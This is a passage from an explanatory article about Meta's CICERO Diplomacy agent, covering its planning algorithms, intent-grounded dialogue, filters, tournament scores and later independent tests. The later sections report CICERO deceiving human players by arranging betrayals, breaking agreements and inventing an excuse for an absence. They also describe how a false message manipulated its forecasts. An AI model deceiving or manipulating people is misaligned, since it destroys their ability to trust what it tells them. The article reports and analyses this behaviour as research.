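# CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI agent: how it worked, what it achieved and how the result has held up

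## The game of Diplomacy and the agents that played it without talking, 2019–2022

CICERO is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before every move. Meta's FAIR laboratory built it, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented it in the journal *Science* in late 2022. The agent wrote its own messages in English, and over 40 online games it averaged more than twice the score of the people it played. The part of the system that chooses moves and predicts other players' moves came out of earlier work on a version of the game without talking. That work found that an agent can become very good at Diplomacy by practicing against itself and still make a poor ally for a human, a problem that matters for everything CICERO did later.

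### The rules and the scoring

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The board is a map of Europe in 1901, and seven players each control one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 regions, 34 are supply centers. Each power starts with three or four centers and an equal number of armies and fleets. Every year has a spring move and a fall move. In winter, players with more centers than units may build units, and players with fewer must disband some. Whoever reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins outright.

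Diplomacy has no dice and all units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot beat a lone defender without support from another unit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. The two armies bounce, meaning neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseille to support the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy moves from Piedmont against Marseille, that attack cuts the support and Paris and Munich bounce again, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

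All players write their orders secretly and reveal them simultaneously, so each needs to know beforehand what the others will do. Before each move, they therefore hold private one-to-one conversations about anything they like. Their promises are not binding, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Players call this full-press Diplomacy. In the no-press variant, they may only submit orders, but they can still communicate through them. Supporting another player's unit works as an offer of alliance, and some players deliberately write impossible orders as hints.

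Most games end without an outright winner, either by agreement or at a fixed date. Researchers then usually use sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player's score is the square of their center count divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. If a game ends with counts of 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares are 100, 64, 36, 25, 9, 4 and 0, which add up to 238. The leader gets 100/238, or 42%, the runner-up gets 27%, and the player with two centers gets under 2%. A leader also scores more when the other centers are evenly divided. With 10 centers against six rivals holding 4 each, the leader would get 51%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, about 14.3%, which is the baseline for judging every result.

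### Why self-play is not enough

Many famous game programs learned by self-play, playing copies of themselves and reinforcing whatever worked. This succeeds in chess, Go and two-player poker because they are finite two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side in such a game has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Certain self-play algorithms converge to a strategy of this kind without ever seeing a human play. If there are several such strategies, any of them will do, because each carries the same guarantee against every opponent. In a balanced game, a program that plays one is unbeatable on average.

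The argument fails in cooperative games. Driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten simulated drivers together on a small grid and repeated the training several times. Different runs settled on different sides of the road. Drivers did well with the partners they had trained with but worse with drivers from a run that had settled on the other side. More self-play would not have helped, because nothing in the game favors either side. Adding a small sample of the existing drivers' behavior to the training objective did help.

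The guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, even though the game is zero-sum across all seven players, because any two can gain together at the expense of the other five. Allies also have to coordinate their moves exactly. A unit that supports an ally's move to Burgundy contributes nothing if the ally goes to Belgium. An agent from a population in which the French army always attacks and the Italian army always supports may be useless in one where the roles are reversed. Self-play did reach superhuman strength in six-player poker, but Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

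### Copying humans, then searching: DipNet and SearchBot

An agent can learn human conventions by copying humans. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected 156,468 human games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the orders people gave. Researchers call this behavioral cloning. It produces a policy, which is a probability distribution over the actions a player might take. DipNet takes the board and the previous turn's orders as input and generates orders one unit at a time, so that later orders can fit earlier ones. It predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when given the human's actual preceding orders, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions of them. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert, until then the strongest hand-written program, won outright in 28.9% of games, while one Albert playing six DipNets won 5.8%.

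Paquette and colleagues then trained DipNet further through self-play, but its overall rating did not rise and its cooperation got worse. An order supporting another power's unit counted as decisive if the attack or defense would have failed without it. Such decisive orders made up 10.2% of the copying agent's supports for other powers but only 5.3% after self-play, although the agent now supported other powers more often. The same measure suggests that conversation helps people cooperate. In human games without talk, 7.7% of supports for another power were decisive, compared with 23.6% in games with private talk, while the share of support orders that went to other powers was nearly the same.

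Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind did better with self-play by starting from a policy trained on human games and improving it in small steps. At each step, their agent sampled a set of candidate actions, tested them against sampled orders for its opponents, and trained on the best one. Some versions tested candidates against a mixture of older policies to keep the agent from adapting only to its latest one. Sampling was necessary because, by their estimate, a single turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders across the players.

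The larger jump came from search during the game. SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, begins with a policy cloned from above-average players and a value function, a network that estimates each player's final score from a position. On every turn it does the following:

1. For each of the seven players it lists the actions that the cloned policy rates most likely, usually five per unit on the board.
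2. It treats the turn as a small game in which everyone picks from these lists. To score an outcome, it plays two or three further moves with the cloned policy and then asks the value function.
3. It solves the small game approximately by regret matching. Over hundreds or thousands of rounds, each simulated player shifts toward the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds.
4. It plays its own part of the solution.

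Adding one turn of search raised the cloned policy's score against six DipNets from 20.2% to 51.1%. Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games on webDiplomacy.net, where it averaged 26.6%, give or take 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. They also invited the first- and second-place finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of the same bot. The two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNets, 22.5% against the cloned policy and 5.7% against SearchBots. The last figure comes from 35 games and does not show that SearchBot is unexploitable, since a program trained to exploit it scored at least 42% against a fast imitation of it.

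Regret matching isn't guaranteed to find good play in a seven-player game. It seems to have worked here at least partly because the candidate actions and the estimates of future outcomes both came from human games, which kept the search close to how humans play. The next agent used no human data.

### DORA: strong alone, a stranger among humans

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. Two networks, one proposing actions and one valuing positions, start from random settings. In each position the agent solves a one-turn game over the proposed actions, much as SearchBot does, and both networks then train toward the solution. A good action may never come up if the proposal network has never rated it highly. To find such actions, DORA takes the actions already in the solution, randomly changes the orders of a few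 neighboring units, and adds a changed version if it does better.

The first test used a two-player variant, France against Austria on the full map, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. Over 26 games against top players of that variant, DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for noise. It won all 13 games as Austria and most of those as France, the harder side. The humans could practice against it beforehand.

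In the seven-player game, however, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% of an even match. One SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse, scoring 1.1%, so weakness alone does not explain DORA's low score. The most telling result came from two DORAs that differed only in the random seed used in training. One copy of the first among six of the second scored 7.5%, and the reverse pairing gave 3.2%, which suggests that the same algorithm had arrived at two incompatible styles of play.

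A version that started from human-trained networks, and kept the human-trained action proposals fixed while it learned, scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. So self-play could add a great deal of strength if something kept the agent close to human play. But that agent still predicted human moves badly, and the constraint on it was crude, with no way to set how far it could depart from human play.

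### piKL: a price on leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, supplied it with an algorithm called piKL. Take a policy cloned from human games and call it the anchor policy, τ. A player choosing a policy π gets the utility

U(π) = u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ).

Here u(π) is the expected score, the sum over actions of π(a)·Q(a), where Q(a) is the expected score of action a given what the other players are doing. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when π equals τ and grows as π gives more probability to actions that humans seldom choose. The number λ is the amount of score deducted for each unit of divergence.

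To find the best π, differentiate with respect to each π(a), with a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

Q(a) − λ·[log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1] − μ = 0.

Since μ and λ are the same for every action, solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ).

Each action starts with its human probability and gets a boost that depends on its value. When λ is very large, the boost is nearly equal for all actions, so the policy stays close to the human anchor policy. When λ is close to zero, the highest-value action gets almost all the probability.

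The value of λ can change which move piKL favors. Suppose humans in some position play a safe move 90% of the time and a bolder one 10%, and the safe move is worth 0.10 and the bolder one 0.14. The human odds are 9 to 1 for the safe move, and piKL multiplies them by exp(−0.04/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, so piKL plays the safe move about 86% of the time. With λ = 0.01, they fall to about 0.16 to 1, and it plays the safe move about 14% of the time. The two moves are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.018.

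In a real turn, the values Q(a) depend on what the other players do, and piKL models those players as solving the same kind of problem. The algorithm therefore repeats a loop in which each simulated player samples an action, updates the average value of its options against what the others just played, and recomputes its policy. Jacob and colleagues prove that the resulting average policy stays within a divergence of D/λ from the anchor, where D is the highest possible reward. With scores capped at 1 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 10, which is too loose to guarantee much in practice, so the evidence for piKL comes from experiments.

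Jacob and colleagues measured how well each version predicted orders in 226 human no-press games and how it scored against six copies of the cloned policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat unrestricted search by roughly 5% in score and 6% in accuracy, so a small penalty improved its play against human-like opponents.

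CICERO later ran piKL with an anchor policy that also took the players' messages into account.

### Diplodocus and the 2022 tournament

A single λ treats all players as equally attached to human habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a variant called DiL-piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in every round of the calculation. During play, it drew λ uniformly from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the two-move example, the two smallest values put almost no weight on the safe move, so the average over all four predicts it about 25% of the time. The forecast covers both players who stick to habit and players who calculate. After the opening turn, the agent plays with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts roughly human behavior from the others and chooses nearly the best reply it can find.

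The Diplodocus agent is essentially DORA, except that it replaces regret matching with DiL-piKL and adds a human anchor that stays fixed throughout training. Its two versions use different λ values in self-play, 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six humans, who knew that a machine was playing but not which power it had. The organizers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion. DORA and BRBot, which had learned the best reply to the cloned human policy, also took part for comparison. The table also shows each agent's score from separate games among a mixed pool of programs.

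| Agent | Score against humans, 50 games | Elo rank among 43 participants | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games. The margins of error are too wide for the tournament to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. They are also too wide to distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot, though the gap between them is large in the games among programs. The evidence of a difference between Diplodocus and DORA is much stronger. DORA had beaten top specialists in the two-player game but was about an average player among six humans.

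Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, though they disagreed about which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

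## How CICERO was built and how it scored, 2022

Diplodocus could cooperate with people only through its orders. CICERO kept the same kind of planning and added a language model. The planner now had to account for people's messages, and the language model had to write about the moves the planner had chosen.

Bakhtin and colleagues connected the two with what they call intents. An intent is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient of a message, covering the current turn and the next few. In one of their examples, CICERO plays England and suggests a bounce in the English Channel. France declines because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. CICERO then does the following:

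1. The planner predicts everyone's orders in light of the reply and picks CICERO's own, here a move from London to the North Sea.
2. It picks a likely and useful order for France, here the move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic.
3. The language model takes both orders, along with the board and the conversation, and drafts a message: "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."
4. Filters reject drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt CICERO's position.

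CICERO replans every time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays its latest plan. A message that matched the plan when CICERO sent it can therefore differ from the orders it submits a few minutes later.

### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

The language model began as R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter network already trained on internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net. It learned to predict each message from the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating on a scale of 1 to 5. During play, CICERO always set the rating to 5 to imitate the stronger players.

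Such a model writes what a person might have written, which may be unrelated to CICERO's plan. To follow a plan, it had to learn from messages labeled with their intents, but the game records contain no such labels. The orders that players submitted are a poor substitute, because players lie and change their minds after later messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies out of its training data, they gave each turn a lie score:

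L = max over pairs (i, j) of Σ P(i sends m to j at the start of the next turn).

The sum runs over a set of accusations m, such as "you lied to me last turn." A dialogue model estimates each probability from the turn's conversation and the orders that followed. If a player promised support and then attacked, an accusation becomes more likely and the score rises. The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

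To label a message, Meta's researchers cut the conversation off right after it and added a line from each side saying, "I've entered those orders." This invented agreement pushed the model to predict what the message proposed. Suppose England offers to support France's army in Belgium, and France answers that the army is moving to Holland. England's offer is still labeled as support for an army staying in Belgium. England's next message, which agrees to help with the move, is labeled with the new plan.

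On 194 messages that the team labeled by hand, the basic order-prediction model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing suspect turns raised it to 97%. The overall improvement is large, but the last gain amounts to about eight messages, so the test is weak evidence that the lie score helped.

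Two expert players then rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 game situations. Both had co-written the paper and picked situations they found interesting, but they did not know which version wrote each message.

| Information given to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Better than an average human's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
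| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Knowing the board mostly stopped the model from describing positions that did not exist. Intents did more to keep it on the plan.

### Planning around a conversation

Messages affect CICERO's planning through piKL's anchor policy, which here is a forecast of everyone's orders based on the board and CICERO's own conversations.

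On its own, the forecast is easy to manipulate. In one position, it gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to anything, but the forecast changed to an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that people in the training games usually sent such messages after a real agreement, so the model learned to treat them as a sign of the move. piKL corrects for this by also taking into account how good the move would be for the player making it.

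A fight between France, played by CICERO, and England shows how the two parts interact. CICERO has just asked, "Do you want to call this fight off?" Bakhtin and colleagues compare three possible replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. CICERO puts the chance of an English withdrawal at 85%, pulls its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
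- England refuses, saying it cannot trust CICERO. CICERO now expects an attack with about 90% probability, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.
- England agrees, but only if CICERO also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would expose it too much.

When England makes an offer, CICERO's planner estimates what England will do, based on what England has written and what it stands to gain. No part of CICERO judges whether the offer is sincere.

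CICERO's simulation also has to keep conversations private. If CICERO, as Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, the simulated France should not be able to react to that plan. So CICERO runs piKL separately with each of the six other players, using only its conversation with that player. In each of 256 rounds, CICERO and that player sample actions, and a policy trained without dialogue fills in orders for the other five.

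This produces six separate forecasts, but the other players also talk to each other. Germany may have promised to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. CICERO cannot determine which, but the two players' orders should match. CICERO therefore samples 1,000 combinations of orders from the six forecasts and gives more weight to combinations whose orders occur together more often than chance would predict.

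CICERO finally chooses the action a that maximizes

u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.003,

where u(a) is its expected score against the combined forecast and τ(a) is the action's probability under the dialogue-based anchor policy. The second term favors moves that fit what CICERO has said, but only weakly. If one move is ten times as likely as another under the anchor policy, it gets an advantage of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of final score. CICERO will take the less expected move if it promises more than that. When forecasting other players, it uses λ values from 0.001 to 0.3, before adjusting them to the position, so conversation generally shapes its expectations of others more than its own choice.

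The value function behind u came from self-play without messages, since simulating conversations throughout training would have taken too much computation. To compensate, the team anchored self-play to a model that predicted all seven players' orders jointly. The people in the recorded games had talked, so their coordination appears as correlations between their orders. An agent using this value function scored 55% against six coordinating opponents, compared with 47% for one trained with the Diplodocus method.

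### Choosing a request and filtering the drafts

CICERO's half of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient's half, it considers only actions that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in its forecast for that player and in a model of what people propose in such conversations. From these it picks the action that helps CICERO most. It can therefore suggest a move that is better for CICERO than the one the recipient had in mind, but not one that people would rarely propose. The human-imitation model fills in the later turns.

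The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones. The team generated the corruptions automatically, for example by swapping place names or having a weak model fill in deleted words, and added sets that targeted errors with numbers, negations and justifications. The filter rejects a draft if any classifier flags it. On 362 expert-annotated messages, it caught 83% of the nonsense.

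The filter was also very strict, rejecting 53% of drafts in the league games. On the 1,448 messages used to set its thresholds, it flagged 63%, although annotators had marked only 24% as nonsense, so about two thirds of the flagged messages were acceptable. Rejecting acceptable messages is tolerable when the model can quickly write another draft, provided the filter does not disproportionately pass messages with little content. Bakhtin and colleagues checked for this and found that filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%.

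Another filter checks whether a draft matches the intent. It compares the probability of CICERO's planned move before and after adding the draft to the conversation, and rejects the draft if the probability falls by more than 0.005. In a test set of 1,013 messages, 20 contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of them (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

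Messages based on intents, which reflect CICERO's real plan, may reveal a coming attack to its victim. The value filter addresses this problem. For each of eight drafts, CICERO predicts how the recipient would respond and calculates the expected score of its planned move given that response. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, it discards the bottom three and picks one of the others at random. When expert players preferred one message to another, they chose the accepted message over the rejected one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

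Simple rules also blocked insults, repetition, very short replies and topics such as time zones, about which CICERO could only make things up. Some errors still got through. In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO asked Italy to move to Venice and then objected to the move, and Italy had to point out that CICERO had suggested it.

### Forty games of blitz

CICERO played 40 games in a webDiplomacy.net league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Negotiation lasted five minutes per turn, and games ended after the game year 1908, so each took under two hours. CICERO faced 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. To keep up, it used a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent and another to update its orders. A member of Meta's team, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, described the league as a mix of new players and people who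 had done well in other tournaments.

CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Meta described this as "more than double the average score of the human players" and added that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Both statements are accurate but need explanation.

Since scores are shares of 100%, every point CICERO gained lowered its opponents' average. Its 25.8% left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. Any player who averages more than 25% will have more than double the average of the rest. CICERO scored 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result and close to what Diplodocus scored in a tournament played without talking. If blitz scores vary as much as the scores in that tournament did, CICERO's margin of error is about 4.5 points, which leaves its average well above an equal share.

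CICERO's rank depends on which participants count. Bakhtin and colleagues list every participant's average score and number of games, which makes a recount possible:

| Participants included | Number | CICERO's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th |
| More than one game | 46 | 4th |
| Five or more games | 19 | 2nd |

CICERO ranked tenth of all 83 participants, just outside the top 10%, but fourth of the 46 who played more than one game, which is inside it. Leaving out people with a single game is reasonable, because one lucky game can produce a very high average, and six of the nine people above CICERO had played only once. The strongest rival with a substantial record averaged 35.1% over 11 games. By the same rough calculation, that average is uncertain by 8 or 9 points, so the league results are too uncertain to show which of the two was better. They also don't show how CICERO would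 do against the world's best players or in games with hours or days for negotiation.

Within the league, CICERO also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Each could play up to six games, and they were ranked by their average score in their best three. This scoring favors people who play often, and only six participants played five or more games, so the win adds little evidence beyond the league result.

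### What the players knew

Nobody told the players beforehand that one of their opponents was a machine. webDiplomacy disclosed that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but not that CICERO was in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to try to identify it and treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had said they tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

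After the experiments, the team told all participants about CICERO, gave them a way to contact the researchers and asked for consent to publish their conversations with the agent. Participants could refuse publication, but they had already taken part by the time they were asked.

Noam Brown, one of CICERO's creators, said in No Priors' *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* that the team had feared players would discover the bot within five games, perhaps two, and had hoped to get ten games of data. CICERO played 40 games, and no player wrote anything during them that showed they thought they were playing a machine. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of CICERO's accounts, but the suspicion did not spread.

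This is weaker than passing a Turing test, in which the judge knows one party may be a machine and tries to identify it. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown recalled that CICERO sometimes denied having written things that were still visible in the chat. People assumed the other player was tired, drunk or joking. Brown thought anyone looking for a bot could have spotted it.

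### A case for hand-built systems?

Three days after the announcement, the scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in an essay in Communications of the ACM that they were impressed by CICERO and called it "hardly a poster child" for the idea that progress comes simply from larger models. People had divided the work among specialized modules and decided how these would interact, and experts had annotated thousands of messages. Marcus and Davis also saw the system as partly neurosymbolic because it tied sentences to explicit game orders, combining neural networks with symbols whose meaning its designers had fixed.

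CICERO's design supports this well. Bakhtin and colleagues call intents an interface between "symbolic reasoning and neural dialogue generation," and the expert ratings suggest that intents made messages fit the plan more often. Marcus and Davis also noted that CICERO is so specialized that a change to the map or the rules might mean retraining it almost from scratch, after waiting for people to play another 125,000 games.

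One reply is that CICERO relied more on learning than this account suggests. Trained networks wrote the messages, labeled the intents, forecast the orders and did most of the filtering. The handwritten rules blocked about 15% of a sample of 1,330 drafts, while the trained nonsense classifiers rejected more than half of the drafts in the league. The team trained the dialogue model on 256 GPUs. But people still decided how the parts fit together, so this only narrows the disagreement.

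Brown's later view is a more serious challenge. He told Latent Space that the language model's quality had been a bottleneck for CICERO and that the project taught the team how much larger models help. He expected scale to make much of the scaffolding that developers build around language models unnecessary. He had once believed that an agent needs an explicit model of the other players, as CICERO has, but now thought that sufficiently capable AI models develop one on their own. On this view, CICERO's structure made up for a small, weak language model and is little evidence of what a stronger one would need. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) gives this view some support, since it presents a framework in which general-purpose language models play the full game without Diplomacy training.

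Bakhtin and colleagues did not report testing a much larger language model without the planner, so CICERO's results cannot show whether such a model would have needed one. They do show that the hybrid design worked with the small model the team had in 2022. Brown, who worked at OpenAI by 2025, had said on No Priors that imitation alone produces weak players because it lacks planning, but he predicted that general models would come to do this reasoning themselves. He did credit the explicit design with one advantage unrelated to playing strength. Because CICERO's messages started from specific orders, researchers could see which plan it was pursuing and steer what it said.

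## Did CICERO win by talking, and was it honest? The tests of 2022–2024

The league score cannot show how much CICERO's messages helped, because no silent version played there. Diplodocus had done about as well against people in games without messages, so good planning might account for much of CICERO's result. The later dispute over whether the messages were honest depends on how CICERO produced them.

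### Meta's tests with and without messages

Bakhtin and colleagues thought it impractical to run many more tests with people, so they compared versions of CICERO in games played only by programs. In each pairing, one agent played 280 games against six copies of another, 40 as each power. The opponents were usually imitation agents, which copy human moves and messages without planning.

| Agent facing six imitation agents | Average score |
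|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| CICERO sending no messages | 13.7% |
| CICERO sending none and ignoring those it received | 10.8% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% |

Sending messages more than doubled CICERO's score, but their content hardly mattered. CICERO did at least as well without intents or filters, because more of its drafts were sent. The number of messages predicted the score almost perfectly. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, and the imitation agents had learned to treat any talkative player as an ally.

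Planning mattered as much as dialogue in these games. An imitation agent with dialogue and a version of CICERO without it both scored about 14%, while an agent with both planning and dialogue scored 32%.

Six copies of CICERO were harder to persuade. Sending them four times as many messages raised the score from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error. A version that neither sent messages nor took account of incoming ones scored 10.5% against them, so communication still added about four percentage points.

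The league games provide some evidence about people. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often CICERO and another player coordinated a supported move, meaning that one ordered support for a move and the other made it. This happened 2.6 times per game. The count fell to 2.1 when the team substituted the orders CICERO had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone sent a message. It was 1.6 with orders from Diplodocus, which ignores messages. The human players in those games coordinated 3.5 supported moves per game.

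So talking during the turn added about one coordinated move every two games. This figure underestimates what talk contributed overall, because the start-of-turn plans could already reflect conversations from earlier turns. But the comparison kept the other players' real orders, which they had chosen after talking with CICERO, and this probably made the substitute orders look worse than they would have in a real game.

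### Games against people who knew about the bot

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested CICERO's communication independently. The tests began with 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. In a third of the games, these three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old human games.

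Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centers. The best form of communication added 0.2 centers more than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. An equal share of the board is 4.9 centers, so the interval includes gains large enough to be useful. Because copies of CICERO barely respond to extra talk, these games are weak evidence about how talk affects people.

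The researchers then ran 24 games with players from Diplomacy forums, whom they paid at least $70 per game and told that a computer would take part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. A copy of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games.

The result is less dominant than it sounds, because copies of CICERO held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had an equal chance of winning, those copies would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so CICERO was probably the stronger player. It also averaged more centers than the humans with each of the seven powers, by between 0.2 as Italy and 6.9 as Austria. But humans playing with three to five copies of the same program may do worse simply because they don't share its habits, as SearchBot did when it played with six copies of DORA.

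To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and logged CICERO's plans. They found suggestions using software that translates messages into structured descriptions of moves. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move and then made it. About 8% of messages from both humans and CICERO contained an attempt to persuade. Humans persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while CICERO persuaded humans 10.9% of the time.

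The persuasion detector was fairly accurate, with 81% of the cases it flagged being real and 72% of the real cases found. The gap between humans and CICERO is therefore hard to explain by measurement error alone, but CICERO's arguments may not have been worse. CICERO tends to request moves that it already rates as likely, and a request cannot count as a success if the recipient had already planned the move. People also knew that a bot was playing and may have discounted its suggestions.

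The human players' guesses about which opponents were bots had an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end. An F-score combines the share of bot labels that were correct with the share of bots that people identified. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know such agents exist. But roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so someone who labeled every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8. The rise during the game suggests that people learned something, but an F-score alone cannot show how well they distinguished bots from humans.

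### The claim of honesty and the first doubts

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." The December 2022 essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a stronger claim from Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab," though it sometimes changed its mind. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion on the team, gave the same account in MetaAI_Official's online question session. He said CICERO lied only by accident, because its messages matched its plans when it sent them and the plans changed later.

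Honesty was partly a practical choice. Adam Lerer, another team member, said they had abandoned deception because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying." Goff also thought that honest play got better results.

Some people worried about advanced AI thought Meta should not have built the agent. The writer Gwern saw few beneficial uses for it and wrote that "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property." CICERO might, for example, sincerely promise not to take a territory and still favor plans that later made taking it profitable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the main lesson was that Meta had chosen to do such a project. The essay's author was less alarmed and argued, with low confidence, that CICERO applied known methods to a game that rewards deception and contained no new insight that would make AI more deceptive.

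Bakhtin and colleagues warned that a conversational agent might learn to nudge people toward its objectives. They acknowledged that someone could use the technique for fraud and called for more research before anyone deployed it outside games.

### What the transcripts showed

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed the claim that CICERO was honest. They examined transcripts of its games and called it "an expert liar." The journal *Patterns* published their survey in 2024, and the cases in it became the best-known evidence against CICERO.

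The most serious example comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, since CICERO approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

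In the same game, CICERO and England agreed on a demilitarized zone that both would keep their units out of. Soon afterward, CICERO proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.

In the last case, which didn't involve moves, an outage kept CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

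These cases show that people could not rely on everything CICERO told them. They don't show how often it misled anyone, because Park and colleagues selected them and did not count the promises CICERO kept. Park and colleagues also quote Lewis's remark about backstabbing without the qualification about CICERO changing its mind. The transcripts can't establish premeditation, because they record CICERO's messages but not the moves it was planning when it wrote them.

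### How an agent can mislead while following its plan

CICERO replans after every message, but nothing makes it tell other players when its plan changes. The model that determines when CICERO writes uses the conversation and the board, but not the plan. Handwritten rules prompt CICERO to write when it plans to support another player or attack a common enemy with them, but no similar rule applies when it decides not to keep a promise.

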